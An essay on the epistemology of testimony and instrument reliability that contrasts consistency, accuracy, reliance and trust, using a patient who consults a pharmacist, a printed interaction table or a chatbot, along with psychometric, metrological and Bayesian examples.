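# Reliability, Reliance and Trust in the Epistemology of Testimony

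## Consistency, reliance and trust: the basic distinctions

The epistemology of testimony studies when beliefs based on what others tell us are reasonable, when they amount to knowledge, and why. Its best-known dispute goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid, two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers. Hume held that we rightly believe reports only because experience has shown us that they usually match the facts. Reid held that we are naturally disposed to believe others, most strongly in childhood, and that experience later restrains this disposition. A second literature, with roots in moral philosophy, examines what it is to trust someone and how that differs from merely relying on them. The two literatures overlap whenever a person has to accept an answer from a source she cannot check.

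Suppose a patient wants to know whether she can take a cold remedy from the supermarket with a tablet her doctor has prescribed. She can ask a pharmacist, look the two medicines up in a printed interaction table, or type the question into a chatbot. She has no training in pharmacology and can't safely test the combination on herself, so she has no way of checking the answer she gets.

### Four questions about a source

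A source is consistent if it gives the same answer each time, whether or not that answer is right. It is accurate if its answers are usually right. A person relies on the source if she works its answers into her plans. If she would also hold the source answerable to her for a wrong answer, she is doing more than relying on it, and this is usually called trust.

In ordinary speech, the word "reliable" blurs these distinctions. Someone who calls the table reliable may mean that its entries never change, that most of them are correct, or that it seldom marks a dangerous pair as safe. Even the last two differ. A table that marked every pair as dangerous would never miss a dangerous one, but it would be wrong about most pairs if most were harmless.

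A source can easily be consistent without being accurate. If the printer has made an error in the patient's row, the table will show her the same wrong entry every time she opens it, and a second copy from the same press will match the first. Suppose she asks the chatbot the same question ten times and gets "safe" seven times and "unsafe" three times. The medicines have not changed in between, so either seven or three of the answers are right, and she has learned that the chatbot makes mistakes on this question. If all ten answers had been "safe", either all or none of them would have been right, and she could not have told which from their agreement alone. For this reason, people who work with measuring instruments routinely distinguish consistency from accuracy.

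Reliance also differs from trust, since we can rely on things that cannot betray us. If the patient follows the table and falls ill, she may well be angry with the publisher, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the sheet of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of alarm clocks, which can disappoint their owners by breaking but cannot betray them. We can rely on people in the same way. Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by him. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been put out, but he would not have let them down, because he had made them no commitment. But if a neighbour had asked him the time and he had read it carelessly off a watch he knew to be faulty, Fricker observes that the neighbour could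 fairly resent it. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus some further element, though they disagree about what that element is.

Reliance does not require belief. On Richard Holton's account, which many writers on trust accept, relying on something to happen means planning around the supposition that it will, and a person can do that while having doubts. If the chatbot answers "unsafe", the patient can skip the cold remedy for a night without being convinced that the answer is true, since the worst she risks is a blocked nose. Acting on "safe" requires more, because an error could put her in hospital. So what makes it reasonable to act on an answer depends partly on what the answer is and how harmful an error would be, and it may be more or less than what makes it reasonable to believe the answer.

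A different pharmacist has served the patient's family for thirty years. He is kind and scrupulously honest, but he stopped reading about new drugs a decade ago and is often wrong about recent medicines. She trusts him, and would feel let down if he gave her a careless answer. Her trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property he has or lacks, and the two need not match. She may even have had decent grounds for trusting him, given his long good record. The opposite mismatch is also possible. A chatbot might answer nearly every question of this kind correctly while she ignores its answers because she read an alarming newspaper story.

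### Testimony and informants

When the pharmacist tells her that the two medicines are safe together, he gives her testimony. Philosophers use the word much more widely than courts do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. The hearer may then believe it because they were told. An informant is a person whose word someone uses in this way as a source of belief.

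The telling matters, because we can learn in many ways from people who have told us nothing. Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose. Anyone who sees him can work out that the afternoon was sunny. Someone upstairs can work it out too if she overhears him mutter to himself at the front door that he forgot the sun cream, or say so to a companion. He is an informant to the companion, but to the listener upstairs he is only what Edward Craig called a source of information, like a clock or a barometer. In the pharmacy case, if the patient happens to see the pharmacist swallow both medicines, she learns something, perhaps quite a lot. But he has not told her that she may do the same, and if she came to harm by copying him, he would have broken no assurance to her.

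The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two other influential definitions. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the relevant competence, which would exclude the kindly pharmacist's statements about any drug he knows nothing about. Jennifer Lackey also counts words that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended, which would include what the eavesdropper hears. The simple definition of testimony as telling is the most useful for the patient, because it preserves the distinction between being told something and finding it out. It fits the pharmacist easily and the printed table fairly well, since the table's compilers put the entry there for readers to use. But nobody composed the chatbot's sentence for the patient, so we need an argument to settle whether anyone tells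 her anything when it appears on the screen.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

Suppose she believes the answer she gets. Her belief may be true, it may be justified, and it may be knowledge, but it can be some of these without being all three.

Whether the patient's belief is true depends only on the medicines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at, which may well have come up heads even though no one will ever be able to find out. Roughly, a belief is justified when it has the kind of support that makes it proper to hold. If the patient decides by tossing a coin and happens to get the right answer, her belief is true but unjustified. If a careful pharmacist consults the current guidance and answers "safe", and a trial two years later uncovers a harmful interaction, the pharmacist's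 belief was justified even though it was false all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* likewise treats physicists of the late 1700s as justified in accepting Newton's theory, because they had excellent grounds for it, although it turned out to be false.

Knowledge requires more than justified true belief. In a standard example, a normally dependable clock has stopped at three, and someone happens to glance at it at three o'clock. She has good reason for her belief and the belief is true, but she is right by luck. The patient could also be right by luck if she read the wrong row of the table, for a drug with nearly the same name as hers, and the two entries happened to match. Philosophers have debated since the 1960s what must be added to a justified true belief to make it knowledge, and no answer has won wide acceptance.

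Of the three, only justification bears on her decision. She cannot check whether the answer is true, so she cannot use truth as her test, or knowledge, which requires truth. She can ask whether she has enough support for believing it. Some philosophers hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Others hold that a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that generally leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell that it was. This difference may seldom matter to her when she can check the source, but it matters a great deal when she cannot, because the table in front of her may have an excellent record that she knows nothing about.

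### Depending on what others know

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is more rational for someone like the patient to rely on others than to try to learn pharmacology. He began with some of his own beliefs for which he had no evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburetor needed rebuilding. Such a list could go on indefinitely and would include much more than technical subjects. As Lipton (1998) pointed out in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a person can know even her own birthday only with the help of others.

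Hardwig argued that if a layman has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, based on evidence, to believe it, then the layman has good reasons to believe it too. He thought this holds even if the layman has not carried out the inquiry, could never become competent to do so, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Far more is known in a complex culture than any one person could learn, so if believing on authority were irrational, it would follow, strangely, that individuals became less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. Someone who tried to think everything through alone would end up, in Hardwig's words, with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs.

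Experts are in the same position. Hardwig described a physics experiment on charmed particles whose report had 99 authors. Around fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, making measurements on 300,000 events to isolate 47. Hardwig remarked that many people who co-author such a paper will not know how a given number in it was reached. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require.

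Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself is open to doubt. He reasoned that the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence. But from the patient's perspective, the pharmacist's word surely makes it more likely that the two medicines are safe together, and many would say that this is enough to make it evidence. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that most of his conclusions survive as long as B's reasons depend on A's, which seems right.

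The condition that B must have good reasons to think A well informed raises a more serious difficulty. Hardwig conceded that a layman who cannot follow the expert's reasons cannot determine whether the person really is an expert. He may catch an obvious quack. He can ask one expert about another, but that only lengthens the chain of dependence. He can also refuse to defer because he thinks the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought that such objections count for more from a layman than among peers, because a layman cannot test the argument directly, as peers can, and has to accept or reject it as it stands. He held that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layman's own, and he admitted that finding the best experts is often an "excruciating" practical problem.

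So the patient is not irrational to depend on a source she cannot check, but it is hard for her to know which source deserves it. The general question is which of these properties would entitle a user to believe or act on an output she cannot check, and how she could tell that the property was present.

The second half of that question is easy to neglect, but a property that nobody can detect doesn't help a person choose a source. Craig built this into his notion of a good informant. As MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, a good informant must be right and must also have some detectable property that goes with being right. Fricker's example is a person up a tree, who is a good person to ask whether a predator is coming and is visible to anyone on the ground. The patient can see a diploma on the pharmacist's wall, a publisher's name on the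 cover of the table, and a fluent paragraph on the screen. A diploma goes with being right to some extent, because examiners fail candidates who get too much wrong. Fluency is a weaker sign, since a chatbot can word a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

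## What makes an instrument reliable

People depend on barometers, clocks and scales every day, although these instruments don't tell anyone anything in the sense defined above. The ways instruments go wrong are also easier to distinguish than the ways people do. Psychologists, metrologists (scientists who study measurement) and engineers each define a dependable instrument precisely, but their definitions differ, so the same bathroom scale can do very well by one definition and badly by another.

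### Reliability in test theory

Psychologists who design tests have to cope with scores that move when nothing about the person seems to have changed. Someone who scores 104 on an intelligence test this week may score 98 next week because he slept badly or guessed with less luck. Classical test theory, which goes back to work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, treats each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

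X = T + E

The true score is the average that the person would get over endless independent sittings of the same test. The errors therefore average out to zero, and the theory assumes that they have no correlation with the true scores. It follows that the variance of the observed scores, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the spread that comes from real differences between people:

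reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If the true scores have a variance of 90 and the errors a variance of 10, the observed scores have a variance of 100 and the reliability is 0.9. Suppose a misprint in the scoring key then adds 2 points to everybody's score. Every score is now too high, but the differences between scores are the same, so both variances are unchanged and the reliability is still 0.9.

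The name "true score" is misleading here, because the true score is the long-run average of what the test produces and so includes the two extra points. A score can therefore be very close to the true score but far from the actual value of what is being measured.

Nobody can take a test endlessly, so nobody can observe T. Test theorists instead estimate reliability from correlations. They give the same people the test twice, give them two versions of it, or compare one half of the questions with the other. If two versions give each person the same true score and have equally large, independent errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability. Giving the same test twice can distort the estimate. A child who takes a reading test in September and again in June has probably become a better reader, so a low correlation may reflect real change. An adult who retakes a test the next day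 may remember his answers, which raises the correlation without making the test better.

A test's reliability also depends on who takes it. If the same test is given at a selective school whose pupils have a true-score variance of only 10, its reliability drops to 0.5, even though the questions and the errors are unchanged. A claim that a test has a reliability of 0.9 is therefore incomplete without the group it applies to. Process reliabilism, the theory that ties justification to reliable ways of forming beliefs, faces a similar problem.

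### Two bathroom scales

Metrologists care about how an instrument's readings compare with the true value of the quantity it measures. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kg steps on an old mechanical scale five times and reads 72.0, 72.1, 72.0, 71.9 and 72.0 kg. He then steps on a cheap digital scale five times and reads 68, 73, 70, 71 and 68 kg, which average 70 kg.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), the field's standard dictionary, defines precision as the closeness of repeated readings to one another and trueness as the closeness of the average of infinitely many readings to a reference value. The mechanical scale is precise but lacks trueness because its extra 2 kg is a systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably from one reading to the next. The digital scale has trueness, as far as five readings can show, but its readings scatter, and this random error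 makes it imprecise. Accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to a true value, and both kinds of error reduce it.

Neither scale is clearly more accurate. If the digital scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg, about two-thirds of its readings will be within 2 kg of the truth, which is closer than the mechanical scale's readings usually are. But about one in twenty will be more than 4 kg out, and the mechanical scale is never that far out. The mechanical scale is better for checking whether the man is losing weight, because the extra 2 kg cancels when he subtracts one week's reading from the next. The digital scale is better for finding out what he weighs, if he is willing to step on and off for a few minutes and average the readings.

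A test theorist would rate the two scales as almost equally reliable for weighing a crowd. Among adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, the variance of the true weights is 225 and the digital scale's error variance is 4, so its reliability is 225/229, or about 0.98. For one dieter whose weight has varied over the months with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the same scale has a reliability of only 1/5, or 0.2. The mechanical scale has a reliability close to 1 in both cases, even though it gives everyone the wrong weight.

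Precision also depends on the conditions of measurement. OIML defines repeatability as precision when the readings are taken in quick succession with the same procedure, operator, instrument, place and operating conditions. Reproducibility is precision when the places, operators and instruments differ. Five readings in one bathroom bear only on repeatability. If the man also weighs himself at his sister's flat and at the gym, and both scales there show about 70, he has evidence of reproducibility that more readings at home could not have given him. Scales that agree can still be wrong, since three scales from a factory with a faulty mould might all show 72.

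### Reliability in engineering

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a device will perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. In the simplest model the device fails at a constant rate λ, and the probability that it is still working after a time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

If a device fails at a constant rate λ, its mean life is 1/λ. For a device with a mean life of 10,000 hours, λ is 0.0001 per hour, and the probability that it survives 1,000 hours is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The probability that it survives 10,000 hours is only about 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of such devices fail before reaching the mean life. A constant failure rate also implies that the device does not age, so one that has already run for 5,000 hours has the same 0.90 chance of lasting another 1,000. This assumption is a fair approximation for parts that fail through random shocks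 but a poor one for a spring that gradually weakens.

Reliability in the engineer's sense requires correct readings only if correctness is part of the required function. A mechanical scale that has been off by more than half a kilogram since it was made may still have a perfect record if its maker requires only that the dial turn and stop at a number. If he requires a reading within half a kilogram, the scale has never met the requirement. Conversely, a scale that is accurate to the gram but stops working within a week is a good instrument by a metrologist's standards and a bad one by an engineer's.

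Some failures are also much worse than others for a person who cannot check. If an instrument's display goes blank, its owner knows that he has no reading, but if its spring weakens, he keeps getting plausible numbers that are wrong. A single failure rate that counts both events alike leaves out the difference that matters most to him.

### Validity

An instrument can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Measuring a person's head with a tape gives nearly the same figure every time, but it would be useless as an intelligence test. Test theorists call a test valid when it measures what its users take it to measure, or when it supports the use they make of it.

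Low consistency limits validity. The random part of a score correlates with nothing, so it weakens the score's correlation with the thing of interest. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and anything outside it cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If an aptitude test has a reliability of 0.49, its scores cannot correlate with later job performance at more than 0.7, even if the true scores correlate with performance perfectly. But even perfect reliability does not guarantee validity. The head measurements might have a reliability of 0.99 and still give an employer almost no useful information.

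Making an instrument more consistent can lower its validity. A psychologist who wants the items of a depression questionnaire to agree with one another could write ten questions about sleep. The answers would be highly correlated, but the questionnaire would leave out most of what depression involves.

Correlations also do not reveal a constant error. Adding 2 points to every score leaves the order of the candidates and every correlation unchanged, but if the pass mark is 50, people who earned 48 now pass. A good validity coefficient is therefore not enough for anyone who has to act on the score itself.

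Metrologists distinguish conformity to requirements from fitness for a purpose. OIML defines verification as providing objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. Validation adds that the requirements are adequate for the intended use. For example, a laboratory that ordinarily uses a procedure to measure nitrogen in water has to validate it again for measuring nitrogen in human blood serum.

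### What repetition can and cannot cure

People who doubt a reading usually take another. Charles Spearman and the psychologist William Brown worked out how much this helps. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k parallel measurements has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.6 and k = 5, this is 3/3.4, or about 0.88. If the total variance of a single measurement is 1, then 0.6 of it is true-score variance and 0.4 is error. Averaging five measurements leaves the 0.6 unchanged, because the true score is the same each time, but the independent errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to a fifth of 0.4, or 0.08. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.6/0.68.

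Each additional measurement improves reliability by less than the one before, and twenty measurements would bring it to about 0.97. The psychometrician Jum Nunnally recommended a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, when important decisions about people depend on a score. A 50-question test with a reliability of 0.80 would need about 238 comparable questions to reach 0.95, and most candidates would be tired by the end.

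The formula holds only if the errors are independent. An error shared by all the measurements makes their average less reliable while raising the formula's estimate of its reliability. Suppose that half of the error variance in the first example comes from something that affects all five measurements together, such as a bout of flu on the day of the exam. The five papers will now correlate at 0.8, because a candidate with flu does worse on all of them. With that correlation, the formula gives the average a reliability of about 0.95. Its actual reliability, as a measure of what the candidates can do when well, is 0.6/0.84, or about 0.71, and adding more papers that morning could not raise it above 0.75.

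Averaging repeated readings therefore reduces the digital scale's error but not the mechanical scale's. The average of five digital readings has a standard deviation of about 0.9 kg, down from 2 kg for a single reading, and averaging a hundred would bring it to 0.2 kg. A hundred readings on the mechanical scale would still give the wrong weight of 72 kg.

Yes-or-no answers cannot be averaged in this way, but people can go with the majority. Suppose a home blood test has a 70 per cent chance of being right each time a woman uses it, and its errors are independent. The majority of five results will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose a harmless substance in her sister's blood interferes with the test, giving it a 70 per cent chance of being wrong each time the sister uses it. The majority of five will then be wrong about 84 per cent of the time. Both sisters see mostly one result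 and a few of the other, so neither can tell from the pattern whether the majority is right. The patient who got "safe" from a chatbot seven times out of ten cannot tell either, and evaluators cannot tell from an AI agent's consistency score whether its usual answer is right.

Under the metrologists' vocabulary, such results are not strictly measurements, because a property like "safe" has no magnitude. That may soon matter less, because the draft of the next edition covers such properties much more fully, using terms mostly borrowed from clinical laboratories, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the joint committee that writes the vocabulary.

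### How people come to know that an instrument is reliable

To find out which of his two scales is right, the man needs something whose weight he already knows, because stepping on them again won't settle it. If the mechanical scale reads 22 with a certified 20 kg weight and 62 with 60 kg, he has good evidence that the error is a constant 2 kg. If the spring instead exaggerated every load in proportion, a scale that read 72 for 70 kg would read only about 20.6 for 20 kg. Metrologists call this process calibration. They first establish how readings relate to known standards, then use that relation to get from a reading to a result. The man can therefore subtract 2 kg from each reading without adjusting the mechanism.

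We then have to ask why the certified weight is reliable. Someone calibrated it against a more accurate weight, which someone else had calibrated. OIML calls a result traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, such as the practical realisation of a unit. The uncertainty grows at every step of the chain. Traceability does not guarantee that the final uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake. The chain also does not end with someone observing the true value, which OIML describes as unknowable in practice. Nagarjuna (2026) makes the depth and calibration of such a chain the basis of trust in scientific instruments. This account explains why a calibration certificate deserves more trust than a shop assistant's confident assurance.

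Metrologists have recently disagreed about what measurement uncertainty is. The current vocabulary defines it as a number describing how widely the values spread. A proposed definition would make it the doubt that remains about a value after measurement. JCGM records that two-thirds of about 450 respondents at an online seminar in July 2025 favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it, and the drafting group kept the old wording. The proposed definition makes uncertainty seem less like a property of the readings and more like the state of a person who has to decide what to believe.

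Calibration covers only the loads and conditions that someone has tested, so users need a theory to go beyond them. For example, a steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, and a voltmeter draws current from a battery, which can lower the voltage it is measuring. Someone who understands why these effects occur can correct for them and predict when the instrument will give wrong readings. The philosopher Keith Lehrer includes this need for theory in his account of knowledge from instruments, which Freiman (2023) summarises in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*. On this account, a person wearing reading glasses need only accept that her senses are trustworthy, but a person looking through a microscope learns things she could not otherwise see, so she must accept both the instrument and the theory behind it. Freiman objects that Lehrer never settles how much she has to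 know about the instrument's inner workings. If she must know a good deal, then hardly anyone who takes her temperature with a digital thermometer comes to know it.

Ernest Sosa set a weaker requirement. On his view, as Freiman reports it, we may rely on our senses by default because evolution made them reliable, but we need some rational basis for accepting what an instrument shows. Experience can provide that basis: the more often a person uses an instrument that gives true readings, the more support she has for relying on it, until she takes its reliability for granted. Freiman rightly objects that Sosa does not explain how she finds out that the readings were true. A track record supports reliance only if she can at least sometimes check the readings another way. A driver who looks at her fuel gauge every day for a year has 365 readings but no evidence that any of them was right. She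 gets evidence when the pump shows how many litres the tank took, or when she runs out of fuel while the gauge still shows a quarter full.

Most people do none of this. They buy a thermometer and believe the first number it shows. Freiman also objects that Lehrer and Sosa both describe a solitary user and leave out everyone else. The user depends on the designer to understand the sensor, the factory to test a sample from each batch, and the shop to store the thermometer away from heat.

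Sanford Goldberg gives the people who design and make instruments a place in the theory of justification. The central idea of *Epistemically engineered environments* is that our practices entitle us to expect certain things of them. Someone who knows how such practices work can also infer that the people in them probably do what they should, much as she can infer that strangers who give directions are usually right. But *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (Goldberg 2012) defends treating instruments and speakers differently, on the grounds that when we believe a speaker, the process that produces our belief extends into the speaker's mind, whereas it does not extend in that way into a mere mechanism such as a clock.

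The stopped clock is the standard example of a belief that is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg argues that if we are entitled to expect people to check their clocks, a failure to check can defeat the justification of someone who reads a stopped one, even if she doesn't know about the failure. Her belief would then be unjustified, and the example would no longer show that a true, justified belief can fall short of knowledge. The example would still work where nobody has a duty to maintain the clock.

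Goldberg's analysis is hard to accept as it stands. Two travellers might each read a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right, one in a well-run station and the other in a village where nobody is responsible for the clock. On his analysis, the traveller in the station may be the one who loses her justification, because somebody let her down, although she seems to have had the better reason to believe what she read. Those who think that justification must be accessible to the believer will object to this. Goldberg counts it as an advantage that, on his analysis, such examples are rarer than philosophers supposed, and he concedes that the detailed cases are difficult.

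## What makes a person a reliable informant

A thermometer that reads too high is faulty or being misused, but a person who gives a wrong answer may believe the right one and have decided to say something else.

### Competence and sincerity

Philosophers usually divide an informant's reliability into competence and sincerity. An informant is competent on a subject if his beliefs about it are usually true, and sincere if he says what he believes. He can have either quality without the other. A pharmacist who stopped reading about new drugs ten years ago may be sincere when he tells a patient that one is safe, but he is no longer competent to advise on them. Another pharmacist might know the current guidance and still tell the patient the same thing because he earns a commission on the drug. A refresher course would make only the first pharmacist more reliable.

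For yes-or-no questions we can work out how the two parts combine. Let c be the chance that the informant's belief is true and s the chance that he says what he believes, and suppose that he is as likely to lie when his belief is true as when it is false. His statement is true if he has a true belief and reports it, or if he has a false belief and says the opposite:

chance of a true statement = cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)

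An informant with c = 0.95 and s = 0.9 speaks the truth 86 per cent of the time. If c is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever s is, so honesty does not make someone who is only guessing more reliable. Oddly, if c and s are both zero, the result is 1, since a person who is always mistaken and always lies will always say something true.

Even an informant who knows the answer may not be competent in the way a hearer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Dretske's example of a wine connoisseur who can easily tell a Medoc from a Chianti. He knows that Medocs come from Bordeaux but wrongly thinks that Chiantis do too. He tastes a Medoc and correctly tells a novice that it is a Bordeaux. Dretske held that the connoisseur knows this but the novice does not, because the connoisseur would have said the same about a Chianti. One could doubt that even the connoisseur knows it. Either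 way, the novice can conclude only that the wine is a Bordeaux or a Chianti from what the connoisseur says.

Unlike an instrument, a speaker can be sincere or insincere. He can lie, refuse to answer, or choose how much detail to give. He can also mislead without saying anything false. The pharmacist on commission would do this if he said that many of his customers take both medicines but left out the two who ended up in hospital. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner and Jennifer Lackey both think the possibility of lying is a reason to demand more of beliefs based on testimony than of beliefs based on perception.

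Peter Graham replied that if free choice made people unpredictable, no hearer could ever have good grounds for thinking a speaker honest, so demanding such grounds would not help. If people are predictable despite being free, a hearer can depend on them much as she depends on her physical surroundings. Christopher Green added that people can deceive our eyes too, with fake objects. Both replies are fair, but a person, unlike a thermometer, may be more likely to mislead when someone stands to profit from the error. A swindler may repay ten small loans promptly to get a large one, so his record on the small loans is poor evidence about the large one.

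### Lackey's two cases

The two-part analysis fits naturally with the transmission view of testimony, on which a hearer can know something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) observe that when we learn something from a speaker, it is natural to think that the speaker must have known it. Defenders of the view often compare testimony with memory, since a person cannot know by remembering what she never knew before.

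Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) contains two well-known cases against this view. In the first, Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, believes in creationism and thinks evolutionary theory is false. She recognises that the scientific evidence against her is overwhelming and admits that she holds her view on faith. She therefore does not think she should impose it on her pupils, and sees it as her duty to teach whatever the available evidence best supports. After consulting reliable library books, she tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She never mentions her own opinion, and the children believe the statement solely because she made it. Lackey holds that the children now know it. Stella does not know it herself, because knowledge requires belief.

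In the second case, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake one kind of animal for another in a fixed pattern. Whenever she sees a zebra, for instance, she believes that it is an elephant. A surgeon then alters the lesion so that her statements depart from her beliefs in the reverse pattern. Whenever she means to call something an elephant, she says that it is a zebra. The same holds for every animal she misidentifies, so what she says about them is always true even though her beliefs are false. Lackey argues that someone who hears Bertha say "zebra" can come to know that there is a zebra.

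On the subjects in question, both women have c = 0 and s = 0. Bertha's lies must also match her mistakes, because someone who mistook a zebra for an elephant and then lied at random might call it a giraffe. Her lies cancel her mistakes, just as subtracting 2 kg corrects a scale that always reads 2 kg heavy. Stella's reading and her sense of duty connect her words to the facts.

Lackey concludes that a hearer needs the speaker's statements to be reliable, and that the reliability of the speaker's beliefs does not matter in itself. If she is right, a speaker with no beliefs, such as perhaps a chatbot, could in principle be a source of knowledge. She thinks the hearer must also have some reason to accept the statements.

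In a third case of Lackey's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a normally dependable eye doctor mistakenly tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells a friend about it. Persia believes there was a badger, but given what the doctor said, she isn't justified in believing it. Yet her vision was working normally, and her friend, who knows nothing about the drops, seems to learn from her that there was a badger.

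### Replies from the transmission view

Faulkner (2009), in his review of *Learning from Words*, accepts that Stella's pupils know something that she does not. He thinks this shows only that philosophers have stated the transmission view badly. Stella is the source of the pupils' belief, but their knowledge comes from someone further back in the chain, such as a biologist whose work she read about. The view requires only that someone in the chain knows.

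Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, also argued that Lackey's schoolteacher case does not refute the orthodox view, but he offered his own counterexample to the more lenient version. As Jäger and Shackel (2025) retell it in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, a creationist teacher finds a dinosaur fossil on a field trip and tells her pupils that dinosaurs once lived there, which the fossil supports but she doesn't believe. Nobody had known that dinosaurs lived there, so she can't be passing on anyone else's knowledge.

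In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel describe a longer chain of testimony. Three devout physicists each expect to show that a certain particle does not exist, since observing it would be compelling evidence against a tenet of their faith. One of them observes it and submits a paper to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and get the same result. Stella then teaches the result in a physics class. None of the four believes it, but Carter and Nickel hold that her pupils come to know it. They point out that the validity of a scientific method doesn't depend on whether the people using it believe the result.

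Tyler Burge, who had defended the lenient version, conceded cases like these but proposed that the chain collectively has the knowledge even if no single member does. Carter and Nickel suspect him of dogmatism. They point out that an instrument that displays its readings in sentences can give its users knowledge, though nobody feels obliged to say that the instrument knows, and they ask why human testimony should be different. Burge's proposal is somewhat plausible for large collaborations, where no single physicist can vouch for the whole result, but it is harder to accept for the teacher with the fossil, who is the only person in her chain.

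Other defenders deny that the pupils know. Robert Audi objected that the pupils are taking the word of someone who would deceive them to keep her job. This is a good objection to Lackey's 1999 version of the case, in which the teacher covers evolution because the school board requires it. A different board might have required the opposite, and she would presumably have taught that instead. But in the 2008 version, Stella would change her lesson only if the evidence changed, which is what we want from a teacher. Audi added that if the pupils also rely on knowing that teachers at their school teach only truths, their knowledge does not come purely from testimony. Carter and Nickel reply that by this standard almost nothing learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge.

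One can also doubt that Stella disbelieves what she says. She appreciates the full force of the evidence, and Jäger and Shackel note that, on some accounts of belief, anyone who does so already believes the conclusion.

The replies about Bertha are more persuasive. Faulkner agrees that someone could gain knowledge from her, but only by treating her like a thermometer and relying on evidence that her statements match the facts. He denies that this is testimonial knowledge, because in the central cases people tell us what they believe, and Bertha cannot do that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an ordinary hearer would know anything. The hearer would assume that Bertha sees animals normally and names them honestly, and both assumptions are false. If she discovered that one was false, she would be alarmed and would stop believing Bertha, unless she discovered that the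 other was false too.

Zimmerman (2008), reviewing *Learning from Words*, finds the case of Stella, the creationist teacher, convincing but thinks Lackey draws too much from it. If Stella told her class why she rejects the lesson, some of the children might find her reasons attractive and stop believing it. This suggests that their assumptions about what she believed had been supporting their own belief. Zimmerman also observes that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so a sensible listener will be wary of any statement that does not reflect the speaker's own view.

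Lackey seems right that the hearer needs the speaker's statements to be reliable. The patient wants a pharmacist who would say "they are safe together" only if it were true, and his private opinion is of no further use to her. But Zimmerman's point explains why competence and sincerity remain the right things to look for. The patient cannot check the reliability of a statement directly, and people whose statements are reliable nearly always have true beliefs and habitually report them.

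### How far a reliable word should move a hearer

Suppose that the manufacturer of the patient's tablets has recalled one box in every hundred. A pharmacy assistant examines the patient's box and says that it has been recalled. The assistant is right about 95 per cent of recalled boxes and 95 per cent of the others. The chance that the patient's box has been recalled is then about 16 per cent, not 95 per cent.

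If the assistant examined 10,000 boxes, 100 of them would be recalled ones and she would correctly pick out 95. The other 9,900 would be good, and she would wrongly condemn 495 of those. So of the 590 boxes she called recalled, only 95 really would be. In general, if p is the probability of the claim before anyone speaks and r is the reliability of the witness, here meaning the chance that her report is correct, the probability after she affirms the claim is

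pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.95, it gives 0.0095/0.059, or about 0.16. If the assistant had said instead that the box was fine, the chance that it was a recalled one would have fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. The assistant's two possible answers deserve very different degrees of belief, even though her general reliability is the same in both cases. The patient should probably still return the box, because exchanging it is little trouble.

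The formula assumes that the witness is equally accurate whichever answer is true. A nervous assistant who said "recalled" whenever she was in doubt might correctly identify 99 of every 100 recalled boxes but also call a tenth of the good ones "recalled". The probability that a box she calls "recalled" has actually been recalled would then be only about 0.09, even though she misses fewer recalled boxes than her colleague.

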